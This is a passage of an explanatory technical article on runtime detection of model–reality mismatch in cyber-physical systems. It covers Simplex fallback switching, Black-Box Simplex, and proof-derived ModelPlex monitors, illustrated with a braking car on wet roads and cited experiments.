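# Runtime detection of model–reality mismatch as a safety fallback

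## What a safety proof assumes, and what a runtime check adds

Runtime detection of model–reality mismatch means checking, while a machine operates, whether the world still behaves as the designers' model predicts, and switching to a simpler, verified controller when it does not. It is part of the engineering of cyber-physical systems, which are machines in which software acts on the physical world through motors, brakes or valves, such as cars, aircraft, medical devices and power plants. Engineers would like to run these machines with capable controllers, such as neural networks, that they cannot fully verify, and a runtime check gives some protection when they do. A controller with a proof of safety also needs the check, because the proof applies to a model of the machine and its surroundings, which may not match reality.

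### What the proof covers

A world model describes how a system and its surroundings behave, and can be written as equations or learned from data. It predicts the next state from a command and the current state, such as a vehicle's position and speed.

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. A minimal world model needs the gap d between car and obstacle, the speed v, and the deceleration b under full braking. The car's stopping distance is then v²/(2b). If the designers set b to 8 m/s², the calculated stopping distance is 25 m. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m.

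The safety limit here is that the gap never reaches zero. Meeting that limit at one moment doesn't show that the system can keep meeting it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit the wall yet but can no longer avoid it. A proof therefore uses the safe set, the states from which, according to the model, the fallback (here, full braking) can keep the system within its limits for all time. For the car, these are the states in which the gap is at least the stopping distance, d ≥ v²/(2b), where d is the gap, v is the speed and b is the braking deceleration.

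In the lecture slides *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, Platzer writes the finished theorem as A → [(ctrl; plant)*] S. A stands for the starting conditions, ctrl for the rules the controller uses to pick commands, plant for the physics, and S for the safety limit. The star lets controller and physics alternate any number of times, and the square brackets cover every possible run. The theorem means that if A holds at the start, every run of this controller in this physics, however long, satisfies S.

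Such proofs usually work by induction on a property that holds at the start, still holds after each round of control and physics, and implies S. For the car, being in the safe set is such a property. Suppose the controller holds the car's speed only if the gap at its next decision will still be at least the stopping distance, and otherwise brakes fully. While the car holds its speed, this rule keeps it in the safe set. While it brakes, the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so a car that was in the set stays in it.

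That last step uses the value of b. On the wet road, the computed stopping distance, still based on 8 m/s², shrinks by only half a metre for every metre the gap closes. The car can then leave the safe set even though its controller acts exactly as the proof requires. If it starts to brake with 30 m left, 5 m more than the model requires, it reaches the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s, or 45 km/h.

When introducing their equations, Hobbs and colleagues warn that real systems generally deviate from their models, and that when the deviation is significant, "safety guarantees derived from the models are invalid". The theorem is still true, but the real system no longer meets its conditions. The system may still be safe without the guarantee. With 60 m left, the car would have stopped on the wet road too, but the proof could not have established this because it used a false value of b.

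In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) distinguish an abstract guarantee, which applies to a model and the data behind it, from an operational guarantee, which applies to a deployed system in its environment. In their formula, the abstract guarantee yields the operational one only if the assumptions linking the model to the system are true. They extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, and labelled each by subject. Modelling accounted for 53.8% of the labels, and sensing and perception together for 8.5%. They suspect that many analyses assume accurate sensing without stating it, which would make it hard for a designer to write a runtime check for that assumption.

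Designers can weaken an assumption by giving the model some tolerance. If the car's model allows any deceleration between 4 and 8 m/s², the proof also covers the wet road, but it then requires 50 m on dry roads too. Ice that allows 2 m/s² would require 100 m, so the proof still doesn't cover it. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives a probabilistic version. An agent moves along a row of cells, and each move succeeds with probability 0.75. The model allows any probability from 0.65 to 0.85. A steady wind from the left raises the success rate of moves to the right to 0.95 and lowers that of moves to the left to 0.55, both outside the allowed range. Tolerance makes a mismatch (a difference between model and world large enough to void a conclusion drawn from the model) less likely, but conditions can still fall outside whatever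 range the model allows.

### How models go wrong

Mismatches come in several kinds. *Learning Discrepancy Models From Experimental Data* (2019), on modelling the gap between a physical model and measurements, distinguishes wrong parameters from wrong structure and also lists unmeasured variables as a difficulty. Mitsch and Platzer's *ModelPlex* (2016), which presents a method for deriving monitors from safety proofs, adds unreliable sensors and unrealistically strong assumptions about other agents. All of these can affect the braking car. The distances below follow from the stopping formula.

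| Kind of mismatch | Model's assumption | Actual conditions | Effect at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter | Full braking gives 8 m/s² | The road is wet and allows 4 m/s² | The car needs 50 m, not 25 m |
| Missing variable | The equations leave out the slope of the road | A 10% descent takes away about 1 m/s² | The car needs about 29 m |
| Wrong structure | Brakes act at full force at once | Brakes take hold half a second after the command | The car needs 35 m |
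| Faulty sensor | The measured gap is the true gap | The sensor reads 10 m too long | At a reading of 30 m only 20 m remain |
| Broken assumption about another agent | The obstacle stands still | It rolls towards the car at 2 m/s | The car needs 30 m |

The same kinds of mismatch appear in published models. *L1Quad* (2023), on the control of small four-rotor aircraft, gives a vehicle whose true mass differs from its design mass as a simple example of model mismatch, and treats wind and ground effect as outside forces that the nominal equations omit. The water-tank model in *ModelPlex* has a structural error because it ignores the influence of the water level on the flow. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) models a collision-avoidance protocol for two aircraft and assumes that the intruder flies straight at constant speed,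 so the proof does not cover an intruder that turns.

The boundaries between the kinds are loose. One engineer may describe the wet road as a wrong value of b, and another as a missing variable for the state of the surface. The difference shows mainly in the repair, which is either a new number or a new equation. A model can also start out adequate and become inaccurate, for example as brake pads wear. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a survey, traces some mismatches to information that became outdated as the environment changed. Tests before deployment can show how well a model represents reality under the test conditions, but a car spends most of its life in other conditions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the more general point that verification relies on models and assumptions fixed at design time, while nobody can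 fully anticipate the situations the system will meet.

### The loop of controller, monitor and fallback

Runtime assurance checks an unverified controller during operation and overrides it when safety requires. It has four parts. The primary controller is the high-performance one that normally acts. The monitor uses measurements, commands or both to determine whether to raise an alarm. The fallback is a simpler controller or a fixed manoeuvre, such as full braking, that engineers have verified relative to a stated model. A switch connects either the primary controller or the fallback to the actuators.

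In each control cycle, the sensors provide the current state, the primary controller proposes a command, and the monitor evaluates it. The switch passes the command on unchanged unless the monitor raises an alarm, after which it sends the fallback's command instead. The classic architecture of this kind is called Simplex. Some designs alter the proposed command slightly rather than replace it. According to Hobbs and colleagues, all these designs aim first to enforce the safety limits and second to stay as close as possible to the primary controller's command.

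In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, on these jets for less than two years, detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The primary controller in this case was a human, but the system's design doesn't depend on how the primary controller makes decisions. Engineers can therefore replace a pilot with a neural network, or one network with another, without repeating the safety proof. The proof rests entirely on the monitor, the switch, the fallback and the model behind them.

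### Three questions that a monitor may answer

The word "monitor" covers devices that answer quite different questions, and an alarm from one of them need not mean anything to another.

A command check tests whether a command is unsafe according to the model. Suppose the car is 40 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and the primary controller requests to hold that speed for another second. This would leave the car 20 m, less than the 25 m it needs to stop according to the model, so the monitor rejects the request. The F-16 rescue was of this type, since the problem was how the aircraft was being controlled, and the system's model of how it flies could be perfectly accurate. But a command check inherits every error in its model. On the wet road, the car actually needs 50 m to stop. If it has exactly 50 m left and the controller requests to hold speed for one second, the check accepts because the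 remaining 30 m is more than 25 m, and the car can no longer stop in time.

A monitor can check whether the world still follows the model by comparing what happened with what the model predicted. A tenth of a second of full braking should reduce the car's speed by 0.8 m/s, but on the wet road it reduces it by only 0.4 m/s. A model monitor checks whether the verified model allows the observed change from one sample to the next. A residual check measures the size of the difference and compares it with a threshold, which has to leave room for sensor noise. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer use separate monitors for the command and the model, captioned "control safe?" and "model adequate?". Either can raise an alarm alone. For example, an unsafe command on a dry road fails the command check but gives no information about the brakes.

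*Is this input unlike the training data?* This question applies when part of the system is learned, such as a neural network that estimates the gap from camera images. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the data used to train or calibrate that component. An OOD alarm does not reliably indicate whether the braking model is right. Deep snow beside a cleared, dry road may make an image highly unusual even though the car can still brake at the full 8 m/s². Thin ice on a road that looks dry may produce an ordinary image even though the car cannot brake that hard.

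Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is also less closely related to the network's own errors than one might expect. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a runtime monitor should be judged by whether it discards wrong predictions, and that very good OOD scores can give a false impression of safety. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies their distinction to vision-based aircraft landing, explains that a network may handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on familiar ones. Safety depends on the set of inputs on which that particular network is accurate enough, and the training data outline that set only roughly.

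### Why the warning has to come early

In ordinary software, it can be enough to monitor the critical property, halt the program when it fails, and let other code handle the error. In their 2018 paper, Mitsch and Platzer call this approach fundamentally flawed for physical systems, because a physical system can't be returned to an earlier state to try something else. A monitor that waits for the gap to reach zero detects a collision only once it has happened. Even checking whether the car has left the safe set is too late, because the fallback is, by definition, not guaranteed to work outside that set.

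Bad commands are easier to handle than mismatches in the physics. A monitor between the controller and the actuators can discard a bad command before it has any physical effect. A mismatch in the physics shows up only in measurements, after the deviation has already happened. Suppose the car on the wet road starts full braking 30 m from the obstacle, and the monitor samples its speed a tenth of a second later. The speed is 19.6 m/s where the model predicts 19.2, so the monitor correctly raises an alarm at the first opportunity. The car is now 28 m from the obstacle and needs another 48 m to stop. The fallback can't shorten that distance, because it is full braking, which the car is already doing.

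An alarm must therefore come while the fallback still has a safe option. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and similar machines, calls anomaly detection ineffective if the response comes when safe intervention is no longer possible. It asks designers to specify the required response and its deadline for each monitored condition. For the car, this means braking earlier than the model requires, or testing the brakes lightly while there is still room to act on the result.

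The monitor cannot determine by itself how much earlier to act. Any margin depends on a further assumption about how far reality may stray from the model, and in *ModelPlex* Mitsch and Platzer say that safety guarantees are impossible if the real system might be infinitely far off. A 50 m margin is enough on a road that allows braking at 4 m/s², but the car needs 100 m on one that allows only 2 m/s², and the designers have to choose the margin before they know which road the car will be on.

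## Simplex switching: when the fallback takes over

Simplex began in the 1990s as a way to upgrade a control system's software while the system was running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) aims to let operators add a new module safely even if it contains errors. *Evolving dependable real-time systems*, by the same authors, explains why this is needed. Off-the-shelf components keep dependable systems affordable, but vendors keep releasing new versions, and some inevitably have bugs. *Dependable system upgrade* (1998) relies on analytically redundant controllers, which compute their commands in different ways but can all control the same process. If the new controller misbehaves, the old one takes over. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998)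 demonstrates the method on plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing.

In 2001 Sha published a more general account, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The principle also applies to software that doesn't control a physical system. For example, a program can let an untested routine sort a list, check the result, and run a slow but verified routine if the check fails, so that the final list is correct whatever the untested routine does.

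Later work applied Simplex to other kinds of untrusted controller. *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (Bak, 2009) applied it to industrial machines. After the Stuxnet worm showed that attackers could reach industrial control systems, *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) adapted it to security. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the first ASTM standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft also builds on Simplex. Today the untrusted controller is often a neural network.

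### One control cycle

Hobbs and colleagues use the term "constraint set" for all states that currently meet the safety limits. The safe set is only part of the constraint set, because it excludes states that meet the limits now but can no longer avoid violating them, such as that of a car speeding toward a wall two feet away.

The safe set must also be forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts in the set never leaves it. Forward invariance depends on both the system and its controller. The braking car's safe set is forward invariant under full braking but not under a controller that holds the car's speed. The choice of fallback therefore affects the size of the safe set. A fallback that used only half the available braking would have a smaller safe set because it would need 50 m instead of 25 m to stop from 20 m/s.

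In each control cycle, the monitor uses the model to compute the state that the proposed command would produce one cycle later. The switch passes the command on if that state is in the safe set, and otherwise sends the fallback's command.

Papers on Simplex often refer to the monitor and switch together as the decision module. Some designs return control to the primary controller as soon as its commands pass the monitor's check again, while others wait for a separate release condition.

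The safety proof is the same induction as for the braking car. It uses the model both to predict the next state and to show that the fallback keeps the system in the safe set.

### Explicit and implicit tests

The monitor needs a fast way to determine whether a state is in the safe set. In an explicit test, designers work out a function h(x) beforehand that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. For the car, h = d − v²/(2b), the gap minus the stopping distance. A monitor can compute h for the predicted next state, or it can compute h for the current state and engage the fallback when h falls to a margin ε. The margin must cover whatever can happen before the next check. (The condition printed in the article by Hobbs and colleagues has the inequality reversed, which would engage the fallback deep inside the safe set. Their explanation says that it acts near the boundary.)

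At 20 m/s with b = 8 m/s², the car's stopping distance is 25 m. If the monitor runs every 0.1 s, the car covers 2 m between checks, so ε is 2 m and the module switches at 27 m. On a dry road the car then stops with up to 2 m to spare, depending on when the check falls. This margin assumes that the primary controller only holds the car's speed. If the controller could accelerate at 3 m/s², the car could be closer and faster by the next check, and the margin would have to be about 2.8 m.

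For more complicated systems, finding h is the hard part. A common method uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases while the fallback acts. The states in which this quantity is below a chosen level form a forward invariant set. Such methods often become impractical when a system has many variables, and the sets they produce may be much smaller than the largest possible one. The module then intervenes earlier than necessary.

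In an implicit test, the monitor simulates the fallback from the predicted next state and checks that every simulated state meets the safety limits, so it needs no formula for the whole safe set. The simulation can't run forever, so it must end in a backup set, a small set of states in which the system can safely remain. A car can stand still, and a fixed-wing aircraft can circle in a safe place. Suppose the car is 25 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s and the primary controller proposes to hold that speed. The next state has a gap of 23 m, and in the simulation the braking car reaches the obstacle at 5.7 m/s, so the monitor rejects the command.

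Hobbs and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two tests. With the implicit test, engineers do not have to find a large invariant set, and if the model changes, they only have to update the simulation. But the test needs more computation during operation, and its predictions become more sensitive to noise as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer. A larger backup set shortens that manoeuvre. The ground-collision system that rescued the F-16 pilot uses an implicit test.

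### Switching or changing the command slightly

Switching from the primary controller to full braking is abrupt, which can wear out actuators and make passengers uncomfortable. Near the boundary of the safe set, the system may also alternate rapidly between the two controllers. Active set invariance filters avoid this by sending the permitted command closest to the one the primary controller proposed. They permit only commands that keep h from falling faster than a set limit, which becomes stricter as h approaches zero.

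For the car, a simple version of the rule lets h fall by at most k·h per second, where k is a constant the designer chooses. When the car brakes with deceleration a, h changes at the rate −v + v·a/b, so the filter requires a ≥ b(1 − k·h/v). With k = 1 per second, a car at 20 m/s needs no braking at a gap of 45 m or more. At the same speed, the filter requires 4 m/s² at 35 m and the maximum of 8 m/s² at 25 m. With k = 10 per second, the filter first acts at 27 m and the required braking rises to its maximum over the next 2 m, almost like a switch.

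Hobbs and colleagues simulated switching and filtering on a vehicle whose primary controller always commanded full acceleration towards an obstacle. The switching versions let the vehicle accelerate and then braked fully. The filters changed the command more gradually and were slightly more conservative. The range of states the vehicle could use was similar in all versions. The filters need derivatives of h and must solve a small optimisation problem in every cycle, but an explicit filter doesn't need a separate fallback controller.

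The filter's formula for the car still contains b. With k = 1, the filter first brakes at 45 m, but on a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop, even if it brakes as hard as possible.

### Black-Box Simplex

Classic Simplex requires a fallback that engineers have verified beforehand. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) notes that there is no direct way to build one when the physics or the safety limits are nonlinear. Black-Box Simplex replaces the advance proof with a check in every cycle, so engineers can also use an unverified fallback, such as a neural network.

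In each cycle, the fallback controller proposes a sequence of commands, starting with the primary controller's command. For the car, this could be "hold speed for 0.1 s, then brake fully until the car stops". The decision module simulates the sequence and accepts it only if it is permanently safe, meaning that the system stays within its limits during the sequence and indefinitely afterwards if the last command is repeated. The module stores an accepted sequence and sends its first command. If it rejects the sequence, it sends the next command from the last sequence it accepted. It does the same if a controller produces nothing or the check takes too long.

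The system is safe if it starts with a permanently safe sequence and the module never accepts an unsafe one, because the stored sequence is then always safe from the current state. Neither controller has to be correct. A module that rejected every proposal would also keep the system safe but would be useless, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. The primary controller keeps control throughout if the system can recover from each of that controller's commands, the fallback finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe sequence.

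Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in simulation. In one case study, robots start evenly spaced on a circle with a radius of 10 units and must reach the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. Both controllers plan by solving an optimisation problem, and the team made them unreliable by limiting solver iterations. With seven robots, the sequence the fallback proposed at the eleventh step would have left two robots on crossing paths. The module rejected it, and the stored sequence brought the robots to safety. With twelve robots, the module used stored sequences ten times, and all twelve reached their targets with a minimum separation of 1.724 units.

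In the other case study, groups of simulated F-16s fly towards each other from points on a circle. The primary controller sends every aircraft straight across, so they would all meet in the middle. The fallback uses neural networks that compress ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design handles one aircraft and one intruder, so Mehmood and colleagues had every aircraft run it against all the others and follow the advice for the closest. They required a separation of 1,500 ft, three times the usual threshold for a near mid-air collision.

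| Number of aircraft | Smallest separation with the networks alone | Smallest separation with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Two aircraft collide | 1,500.5 ft |

Both systems were safe with four aircraft, and the smaller separation is the better result because the aircraft made smaller detours. With fifteen, the aircraft flew in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

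The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft, and the system chose new commands every two seconds. If one laptop simulated the fifteen aircraft one after another, two seconds of computation would cover only about seven seconds of flight for each, while a straight crossing takes nearly two minutes. A real system would need faster hardware or parallel computation to update its plans on time. If the checks finished late, the system would remain safe according to the model, but the aircraft would keep flying stored sequences instead of making progress.

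The separation of 1,500.5 ft also depended heavily on an accurate model. The decision module predicted motion with the same equations that moved the simulated aircraft, so a margin of half a foot was enough. In a real flight, wind could easily cause an error larger than that.

### Why a wrong model defeats the switch

Suppose the car approaches the obstacle at 20 m/s on the wet road, with a module that still uses b = 8 m/s². The module passes every command until the gap is 27 m, because its model predicts that the car can still stop. It then engages the fallback. But the car brakes at 4 m/s², so it has lost only about half its kinetic energy when it hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s (roughly 50 km/h). The monitor, switch and fallback have all worked correctly. A better primary controller would have helped only if it braked much earlier than the module required.

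Classic Simplex protects a system from a bad controller but depends on an accurate model of that system. It works well against software errors because these leave the model accurate. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, distinguishes software errors from physical failures. A physical failure can change how the system behaves, and the original Simplex design may not work for the changed system. Black-Box Simplex drops the need for a verified fallback but still depends on the model. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that their online predictions assume an accurate model, but don't consider this too burdensome because traditional control theory assumes the same.

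### Adding bounded errors to the model

Designers can build some of the possible error into the model. Hobbs and colleagues write such a model as ẋ = f(x) + g₁(x)u + g₂(x)w, where ẋ is the rate of change of the state x, u is the command, and w is a disturbance that can vary over time within a fixed range. The function f describes how the state changes by itself, while g₁ and g₂ describe how the command and the disturbance affect it. The safe set must then be robustly forward invariant, meaning that the fallback keeps the system in the set however w varies within its range.

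An explicit test then uses an h that works even for the worst disturbance. An implicit test computes all the states the system might reach under the fallback, instead of a single trajectory, and requires all of them to be safe. This set is often hard to compute exactly. A slightly larger set that contains it also works, but it makes the module reject some safe commands.

In the car model that tolerates the wet road, w is a braking loss of up to 4 m/s², so h becomes d − v²/8 and the module switches at 52 m. The car also stops in time if wet and dry patches alternate, because the proof covers changes in w during braking.

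This tolerance requires an extra 25 m even on dry roads, or a lower speed at the same gap. At a gap of 27 m, the original module lets the car travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), while the robust one allows only about 14.3 m/s (51 km/h). Small measurement errors add much less distance. If the gap reading may be wrong by 1 m and the speed reading by 0.5 m/s, a module that assumes 8 m/s² of braking has to switch at about 29.3 m instead of 27 m. But if the disturbance could take away 7 of the 8 m/s², the car would need 200 m to stop, and the required distance grows without limit as the possible loss approaches 8 m/s².

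Mehmood and colleagues tested robust checks on their seven robots. With uncertain sensor readings, computing the possible states took about 1.5 ms on a laptop, and with small disturbances at every step about 2 ms, so computing time was not a problem. But the sets of possible positions grew over time because the stored commands do not correct for errors. Over a twelve-step sequence lasting 3.6 s, a speed error of 0.1 units per second adds 0.36 units to an initial position error of 0.1, for a total of 0.46 units per robot. Two robots on a collision course would need up to 0.92 units of room beyond the required 1.7. The researchers did not measure how many more commands the robust checks would reject.

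A robust module still depends on the range chosen for w. On ice, the module that switches at 52 m fails for the same reason as the original. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a fallback that also moves the system back towards the safe set after an unexpected push. This may limit the damage, but the proof doesn't cover it.

### Simplex for deep-learning systems

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, built Simplex systems for two physical machines with neural controllers. They treat the neural network and the software around it as untrustworthy. A hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines, runs the network under Linux in one virtual machine and the monitor and fallback in another, which has sole control of the motors. The monitor and fallback can therefore keep working if the network crashes, misses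 a deadline or comes under attack.

One example is a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor balances upright by turning a horizontal arm. A network controls the motor, and a simple linear controller is the fallback. Nesti and colleagues used an ellipsoid, xᵀPx < 1, to approximate the set of states from which the fallback can restore balance. Here x contains two angles and their speeds, and P is a matrix computed from the model. The fallback takes over when xᵀPx, the instability index, reaches 1, and the network may act again when it drops below 0.1. The gap between the thresholds prevents rapid switching.

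In the illustrated experiment, a push to the pendulum led the network towards instability. The monitor switched to the fallback, which brought the pole back near balance, and the network then resumed control. The paper gives no success rate over repeated pushes. The monitor also checks whether the network's commands arrive on time. Sending the state to the network and receiving a command took at most 3.98 ms in 10,000 samples, just under the 4 ms control period.

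The pendulum's monitor tests the current state, not the state that the proposed command would produce. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing stability requires predicting one step ahead, since a single bad command could take the pendulum beyond recovery. They left the prediction out because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true set of recoverable states, and they report that the problem never occurred in their experiments. To test the ellipsoid, they sampled its boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found that the fallback could recover from every sampled state. This is some evidence that the fallback tolerates small parameter errors, but as they note, sampling can't give an absolute guarantee.

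The other machine is a small rover that drives along a corridor about 20 m long with two turns. A laser scanner measures the distance ahead and at 45 degrees to each side ten times a second. As the rover approaches a wall or obstacle, it enters zones in which the fallback limits its speed to 1.5 m/s and then 1 m/s. In the innermost zone, the rover stops until a person confirms that it may continue. Nesti and colleagues tested the forward zones by driving the rover at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s, and the rover stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 ms.

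Nesti and colleagues also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, raising the maximum from 1 m/s to 2 m/s. The rover wove from side to side, probably because the network had never driven so fast in training, and the zones repeatedly limited its speed. It still reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop. However, the side zones were kept small to avoid constant false alarms in a corridor about 2 m wide, and Nesti and colleagues justify their size by the network's normal limit of 1 m/s. The attack removed that limit, so the run does not show that the side zones are large enough at the higher speed.

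Nesti and colleagues chose the zone sizes by experiment rather than from a braking equation, because the rover's wheels slip on the corridor floor. The results apply to that floor, and on a more slippery one the rover would need more room to stop. The monitor would still begin to slow it down at the same points, because it only compares distances with fixed thresholds.

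## Monitors derived from a safety proof

The rover's designers found their thresholds through trial runs. Designers who have a safety proof can instead derive the monitor from it, so that a passed check means the proof applies to what the machine has just done. Mitsch and Platzer, whose method for this is ModelPlex, point out in their 2018 paper that most other monitors for physical systems come without a correctness proof. Such a monitor may leave out a condition that safety depends on, and then it won't reliably trigger the fallback.

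### From the proof to a formula

The designers first write the controller and the physics as one program and prove it safe in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover. The proven formula has the form A → [(ctrl; plant)*] S from the first section. In this logic, [α]P (box) means that P is true after every run of the program α, and ⟨α⟩P (diamond) means that P is true after at least one run. A program can have many runs because the model leaves some things open, such as which permitted command the controller picks.

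A safety proof uses the box because it has to cover everything the model allows, while a monitor only checks whether the model allows one observed change, which calls for the diamond. If x is the previous measurement and x⁺ the new one, the condition is ⟨α⟩(x⁺ = x), which means some run of the model α leads from the previous measurement to the new one.

Mitsch and Platzer illustrate this with the equation x′ = x² + x. At x = 2 the rate of change is 6, and x keeps growing from there, so it can move from 2 to 3, which takes about 0.12 units of time, but not from 2 to 1. Their model sets no limit on how long the equation runs. If it required a new sample at least every 0.1 units of time, x could only reach about 2.8 before the next sample, and a move from 2 to 3 would also fail the check.

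Searching for a suitable run at every sample would take too long for most machines. ModelPlex therefore does this work in advance, with a proof that turns the condition into arithmetic. A small program from the 2018 paper shows how. In each run, the program either adds 1 to a or sets b to any number up to 3. The choice between the two branches becomes an "or". The first branch gives a⁺ = a + 1 and b⁺ = b. The other gives a⁺ = a, together with the condition that some number up to 3 equals b⁺, which simplifies to b⁺ ≤ 3. The finished monitor is

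(a⁺ = a + 1 and b⁺ = b) or (a⁺ = a and b⁺ ≤ 3).

If the starting values are a = 2 and b = 3, the monitor accepts a change to a = 3 and b = 3 but rejects a change to a = 2 and b = 4. At run time, the computer only has to insert numbers and compare them.

The monitor for a controller that runs in a loop checks one round of control and physics at a time. This is enough because the safety proof is an induction over rounds. The property it carries from one round to the next is called the invariant, J. For the braking car, J is the condition that the car is in the safe set. If J is true at the start and every round passes the monitor, J is true at every sample.

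### Checking commands and checking physics

From one model, ModelPlex derives both a command check, the controller monitor, and the model monitor, which compares two successive measurements.

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, derived a controller monitor for a small robot in a corridor. The robot is at a distance d from the nearest obstacle, its top speed is V, and its controller runs at least once every ε seconds. The model always allows the robot to stop, and it allows any speed up to V if d ≥ εV, because the robot can't cover more than εV before the next decision. For a proposed speed v⁺, the main part of the monitor is

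(d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0.

With a top speed of 0.5 m/s and a decision every 0.2 s, εV is 0.1 m. At 0.3 m from a wall, the monitor accepts 0.4 m/s, and at 0.08 m it accepts only a stop. The rest of the formula checks that the controller has reset its clock and has not altered the distance reading. The untrusted controller can compute its speed in any way, since the monitor uses only the result. The model assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. Bohrer and colleagues justify this assumption on the grounds that the robot drives slowly relative to its braking power.

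*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) illustrates the model monitor with a bouncing ball. The model assumes the ball leaves the ground exactly as fast as it landed, and the proof shows the ball never rises above its starting height. The monitor's main condition is conservation of energy, 2g(x⁺ − x) = v² − (v⁺)², where x is the height, v the velocity and g the acceleration due to gravity. If a real ball lands at 5 m/s and rebounds at 4 m/s, the left side is 0 because the height has not changed, but the right side is 25 − 16 = 9, so the monitor raises an alarm.

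The alarm is correct, since real balls lose energy when they bounce. But the ball is in no danger of breaking the safety limit, because it rises less than the model predicts and so stays below its starting height more easily. A machine that switched to its fallback after every such alarm would lose performance without becoming safer.

Mitsch and Platzer reduce these needless alarms by checking only the facts about the physics that the proof uses. The only fact the proof needs about full braking is that it does not shrink the car's reserve, which is the gap minus the calculated stopping distance, d − v²/(2b). A car 30 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s has a reserve of 5 m if b is 8 m/s². The table shows what a monitor would measure after 0.1 s of full braking.

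| Actual deceleration | New speed | New gap | New reserve | Exact model check | Reserve check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 m/s² | 19.1 m/s | 28.05 m | 5.25 m | Alarm | Passes |
| 8 m/s² | 19.2 m/s | 28.04 m | 5.00 m | Passes | Passes |
| 4 m/s² | 19.6 m/s | 28.02 m | 4.01 m | Alarm | Alarm |

The monitor no longer raises an alarm when a car brakes harder than the model predicts, but it still does for the wet road. The technique is also necessary for many complicated models, because their equations have no exact solution that a monitor could compare with measurements.

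### What happens after an alarm

The 2018 paper adds two theorems on recovery. Both define a fallback as any controller whose commands always pass the controller monitor.

The theorem on bad commands applies when J is true and a proposed command fails the controller monitor. If the fallback replaces the command before it takes effect, J remains true after the physics has acted. The theorem assumes that the physics follows the model, and a bad command gives no reason to doubt that.

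The "model violation recoverability" theorem is much weaker than its name suggests. Suppose the monitor samples every 0.1 s. The step ending at 0.1 s passes the model monitor, and the step from 0.1 s to 0.2 s fails it. According to the theorem, if the fallback takes over at 0.1 s, J is true in every state the modelled physics can reach from there.

But the monitor can't raise the alarm until 0.2 s, when it receives the measurement that reveals the violation. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge this limit, saying that the violation would be recoverable "in the model" if the fallback intervened when the violation began. A real fallback starts one sample later, from a state that the theorem does not cover.

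The theorem also assumes that the physics obeys the model again as soon as the fallback takes over. In the proof, J is true at 0.1 s because the previous check passed. The fallback then sends a command that the model allows, and one round of the model preserves J. The proof does not use the fact that the latest check failed.

The braking car shows how much each assumption matters. At 0.1 s it is travelling at 20 m/s, 25 m from the obstacle and on the boundary of the safe set, and it starts full braking on a wet road. At 0.2 s it is travelling at 19.6 m/s, 23.02 m from the obstacle. The model monitor raises an alarm, but the car would now need 24.01 m to stop even on a dry road. It would hit the obstacle at about 4 m/s if the road were dry from this point on, and at about 14 m/s if the road stayed wet. The theorem applies only if the car starts braking at 0.1 s and the road is dry from then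 on.

Designers can close part of this gap with a margin if they can bound how far the physics departs from the model and for how long. A wet patch that lasts for one sampling period uses up about 1 m of the car's margin, so a car that always keeps an extra 1 m can cross the patch and still stop in time. A road that stays wet requires a margin of 25 m. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer say that without such a bound the fallback provides only "best-effort mitigation of safety risks". The monitor also can't detect a deviation that appears and disappears between two samples.

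### Allowing for imperfect actuators and sensors

An exact monitor would raise alarms almost constantly on a real machine, because actuators and sensors are never perfectly accurate. The 2018 paper extends ModelPlex to handle errors with a known bound, Δ.

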